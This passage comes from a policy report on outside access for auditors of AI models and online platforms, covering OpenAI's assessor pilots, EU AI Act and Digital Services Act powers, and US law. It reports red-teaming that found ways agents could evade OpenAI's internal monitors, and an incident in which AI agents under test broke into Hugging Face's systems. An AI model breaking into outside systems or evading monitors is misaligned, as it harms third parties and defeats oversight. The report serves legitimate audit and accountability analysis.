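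Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give the unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It has also promised to say publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

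These pilots fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes them because OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily and chose credible ones.

Even temporary access can reveal flaws in a developer's monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable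 models. Trying to defeat a mitigation, as these researchers did, can prove that it has weaknesses, but estimating how much misbehaviour it prevents would require comparing behaviour with and without it.

### Six days and seven questions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside investigation that OpenAI allowed. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

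The agreement excluded the topics that an audit of a mitigation would cover. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes or its own investigation. They also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or how to correct it. They couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

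Locking away a model that has just taken part in a break-in is sensible security, but it also removes the control condition. Showing that a fix would have prevented the behaviour requires running the original model in a similar situation. A developer could keep the model encrypted and let a few people, including outsiders, run it in an isolated system for this purpose. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has proposed a similar approach for a full investigation, in which independent researchers could run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's countermeasures address its causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

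OpenAI widened the access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could make the typical agent look more involved than it was. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search meant to find nearly every relevant agent. The two sets overlapped, so the total came to about 1,300.

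Reading every transcript in six days would have required each of the three investigators to read about 70 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Versions of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the analysis may contain undetected errors and that it can't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

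OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed the public report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Any evaluator who depends on invitations faces the same pressure. No contract term removes it, but a legal right of access would reduce it.

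The case also bears on which version of a model outsiders should be able to test. The main model was internal and unavailable to customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest.

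### What the EU can demand from a model's developer

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a *general-purpose model* without being invited by the developer. These models can perform many kinds of task and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The Office may evaluate one when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.

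For an evaluation, the Commission may request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Access through a programming interface is enough for the Commission to run its own input-output experiments. Article 92 doesn't mention retraining, a model's weights or earlier versions. "Further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include remote fine-tuning, but a developer could argue that fine-tuning isn't "appropriate", and the text doesn't settle the question. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation measures. The Commission could then evaluate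 the model again and compare the results from before and after. Only the Commission can start this process. A university or charity that suspects a fix doesn't work can give the Commission its evidence but can't demand access under Article 92.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed provisions on outside evaluators. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined to do so in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories should have independent outsiders test such a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

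After releasing a model, the code's signatories are to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. This suits audits by modification unusually well, because evaluators can compare the two versions to measure what the safeguards do. The comparison does not show whether the safeguards removed an ability or hid it. The provision concerns systemic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it would not help someone auditing a model for bias in hiring.

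The code is much vaguer about how deep access should go before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these standards to their own three levels of access. If they are right, a developer following best practice would not have to let evaluators fine-tune the model, but one working to the more innovative standard would. They also note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the code's benchmark of 20 working days.

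### Annual audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to a different set of companies, including the largest social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks their services create, such as harm to children or elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The Act lists testing and adapting algorithms as one such measure.

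Article 37 requires each of these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor is entitled to all relevant data, access to the premises, and answers to questions. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits other business between the auditor and the platform. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, much as Meta paid the reviewer in its housing-ads settlement.

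The Commission's detailed rules for these audits, adopted in 2023, explicitly include experiments among the tests an auditor may use. Under the rules, the auditor also assesses whether mitigations are effective, including by comparing how a risk was addressed before and after a measure was introduced. An auditor therefore has a good legal basis for asking to run an experiment. But the rules do not require an experiment for every mitigation, and a before-and-after comparison has no control condition.

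The first audit reports, which platforms began publishing in late 2024, came mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. The reports rely heavily on interviews, documents, checks of internal controls and samples of individual cases. These methods work well for a duty such as answering users' complaints, where the auditor can check whether the platform did what was required, but much less well for a recommendation system. For example, an auditor can confirm that a platform designed, approved and launched a measure to protect teenagers without learning whether the measure reduced harm to them.

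If a platform receives a critical audit, it has a month to write a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the auditor's report and its own but may leave out confidential information. If the Commission finds that a platform has broken the rules on systemic risks, the platform must draw up a plan for fixing the problem, which must include an independent audit of whether it carried out the plan's other measures.

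### Data from experiments that platforms have already run

Article 40 also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or to assess the "adequacy, efficiency and impacts" of the platform's mitigations. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The procedure opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

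The rules give the results of *A/B tests* as an example of data the researchers can request. In these tests, which platforms run routinely, a company randomly shows users different versions of a feature. The researchers can't make a platform run a new experiment, but they might obtain a randomised comparison of a feed with and without a mitigation, covering far more people than any browser-extension study could recruit.

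This may be the best legal route to experimental evidence about platforms, but it has serious limits. The company has already chosen what to change, whom to include and what to measure. If it recorded clicks and time spent but never asked users how they felt, researchers can't get that information by requesting data. Researchers also have to know that a test exists. Platforms must publish an overview of the data available, but it need not list every test.

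A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing the data over would endanger security or trade secrets. Godinot and colleagues cite cases in which companies that had agreed or were required to provide data repeatedly delayed access, never granted it, or supplied data with errors that undermined published research. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

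Regulators can get more access. They can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Under Article 69 of the EU's Digital Services Act, Commission officials can inspect a platform's premises, copy records and question staff, and can bring outside experts. Under Article 72, the Commission can order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and to preserve documents. In January 2025, the Commission told X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms for the rest of that year, and requested access to some of X's programming interfaces.

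The table compares the main European provisions.

| Provision | Who can use it | What they can obtain | Changed systems and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | Access to a general-purpose model, including source code | Not mentioned; a broad reading could include retraining |
| Code of practice, after release | Independent evaluators whom the developer accepts | The released model and the version with the fewest safeguards | Two versions to compare |
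| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Auditors whom the platform hires | Data, premises and answers | Experiments allowed as a form of test |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Regulators and vetted researchers | Data, and for regulators also explanations | Results of the platform's own tests |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | The Commission and its experts | Inspections, databases, algorithms, explanations, preserved documents | No explicit power to order an experiment |

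The Commission might achieve more through negotiation than by using these powers. A platform under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. For example, the platform could offer to introduce a mitigation for a random half of its users first and let outsiders compare the two halves.

### The United States

American law gives outsiders much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the effectiveness of their mitigations. Readers can therefore see whether a developer has had its safeguards tested, but the law doesn't give any third party a right of access, so it doesn't ensure that anyone tests them.

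SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues write that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face's systems. Developers shouldn't have to report every simulated attack, so the exception makes sense for contained tests, but it makes much less sense once the model has left the test environment.

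Some bills in Congress would go further. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before deployment and, on request, hand over materials including code, training data and model weights. With these, the department could run almost any of the language-model experiments described earlier, but independent researchers would still have to rely on invitations.

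The closest American equivalent to the EU's rules for platforms has been the occasional court settlement. Meta's settlement over housing ads, for example, covered only one company and one kind of harm, and it has expired.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who have neither a company's invitation nor a legal right to its data can still test its product as users. But terms of service often forbid fake accounts, automated data collection or attempts to get around safeguards, which are ordinary auditing methods. The company can close the researcher's account, which ends the study, or sue.

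In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who ran Ad Observer, a browser extension through which volunteers shared the political ads they saw. Facebook said an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. An official at the commission replied publicly that the agreement did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest. Part of Facebook's complaint was that the advertisers had not consented to the collection of their ads, although the volunteers had.

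Researchers face less risk of prosecution than they used to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and researchers long feared that this included breaking a website's terms. In 2020, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that it didn't. Academics had brought the case because they wanted to use fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and research on bias or on harm to teenagers may not count as security research.

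In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect such researchers from having their accounts suspended. This protection matters because automated abuse detection can't easily distinguish a researcher testing for dangerous answers from a user who wants them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, and offer a fair appeal to anyone suspended by mistake.

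Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model after release or publishing what they find, as long as they avoid certain harms, such as disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A signatory normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. This protection is more useful than a general promise of good faith because it sets out the conditions in advance.

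A safe harbour gives researchers no additional access. Someone who wants to fine-tune a closed model on harmful examples would still face the developer's filters, even if the developer promised not to sue. A safe harbour helps most with studies that need only ordinary accounts or a browser extension.

### The case against wider duties

Companies have good reasons to resist broader obligations. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary access to reverse-engineer details of models, extract training data and copy a model's abilities. Access to weights or training methods would expose far more, and companies couldn't change some of it after a leak. Platforms also hold users' private messages and browsing histories. If platforms had to share these with every qualified applicant, the data could leak from many more places.

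Access also takes up skilled people's time. During the Hugging Face investigation, nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the investigators at some length while the company was still working out what had happened. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits may outweigh such burdens, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. Voluntary assessments show that companies can bear the burdens on terms they chose, but they are weaker evidence that companies could bear them on terms set by someone else.

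Compulsory experiments can also put people at risk, because measuring a safeguard's effect may require a group without it. A company could reasonably refuse to remove a suicide-prevention feature from randomly chosen teenagers for an audit, since doing so would endanger them. This objection is strong for existing protections but weaker for new ones, which companies often introduce gradually anyway. Choosing at random who gets a new feature first creates a comparison group without taking protection away from anyone.

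Rules might also make auditing more superficial, because a company that must pass an annual audit has reason to prefer an auditor who checks documents. A company that invites evaluators because it wants to find problems may show them more than any law would require. For example, OpenAI gave METR transcripts that the original agreement hadn't promised. But voluntary access tends to be weakest where a company expects unfavorable findings, and OpenAI kept its safeguards and planned fixes out of that investigation from the start.

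These objections are stronger against some duties than others. Keeping the previous version of a model for a fixed period, or recording the date of each change to a ranking system, exposes no secrets to outsiders until a regulator has a reason to ask. Letting an approved auditor retrain a model on the developer's own machines carries more risk and needs more supervision. Trade secrecy is a good reason to limit who can retrain a model, but a poor reason to refuse to keep old versions and record changes.
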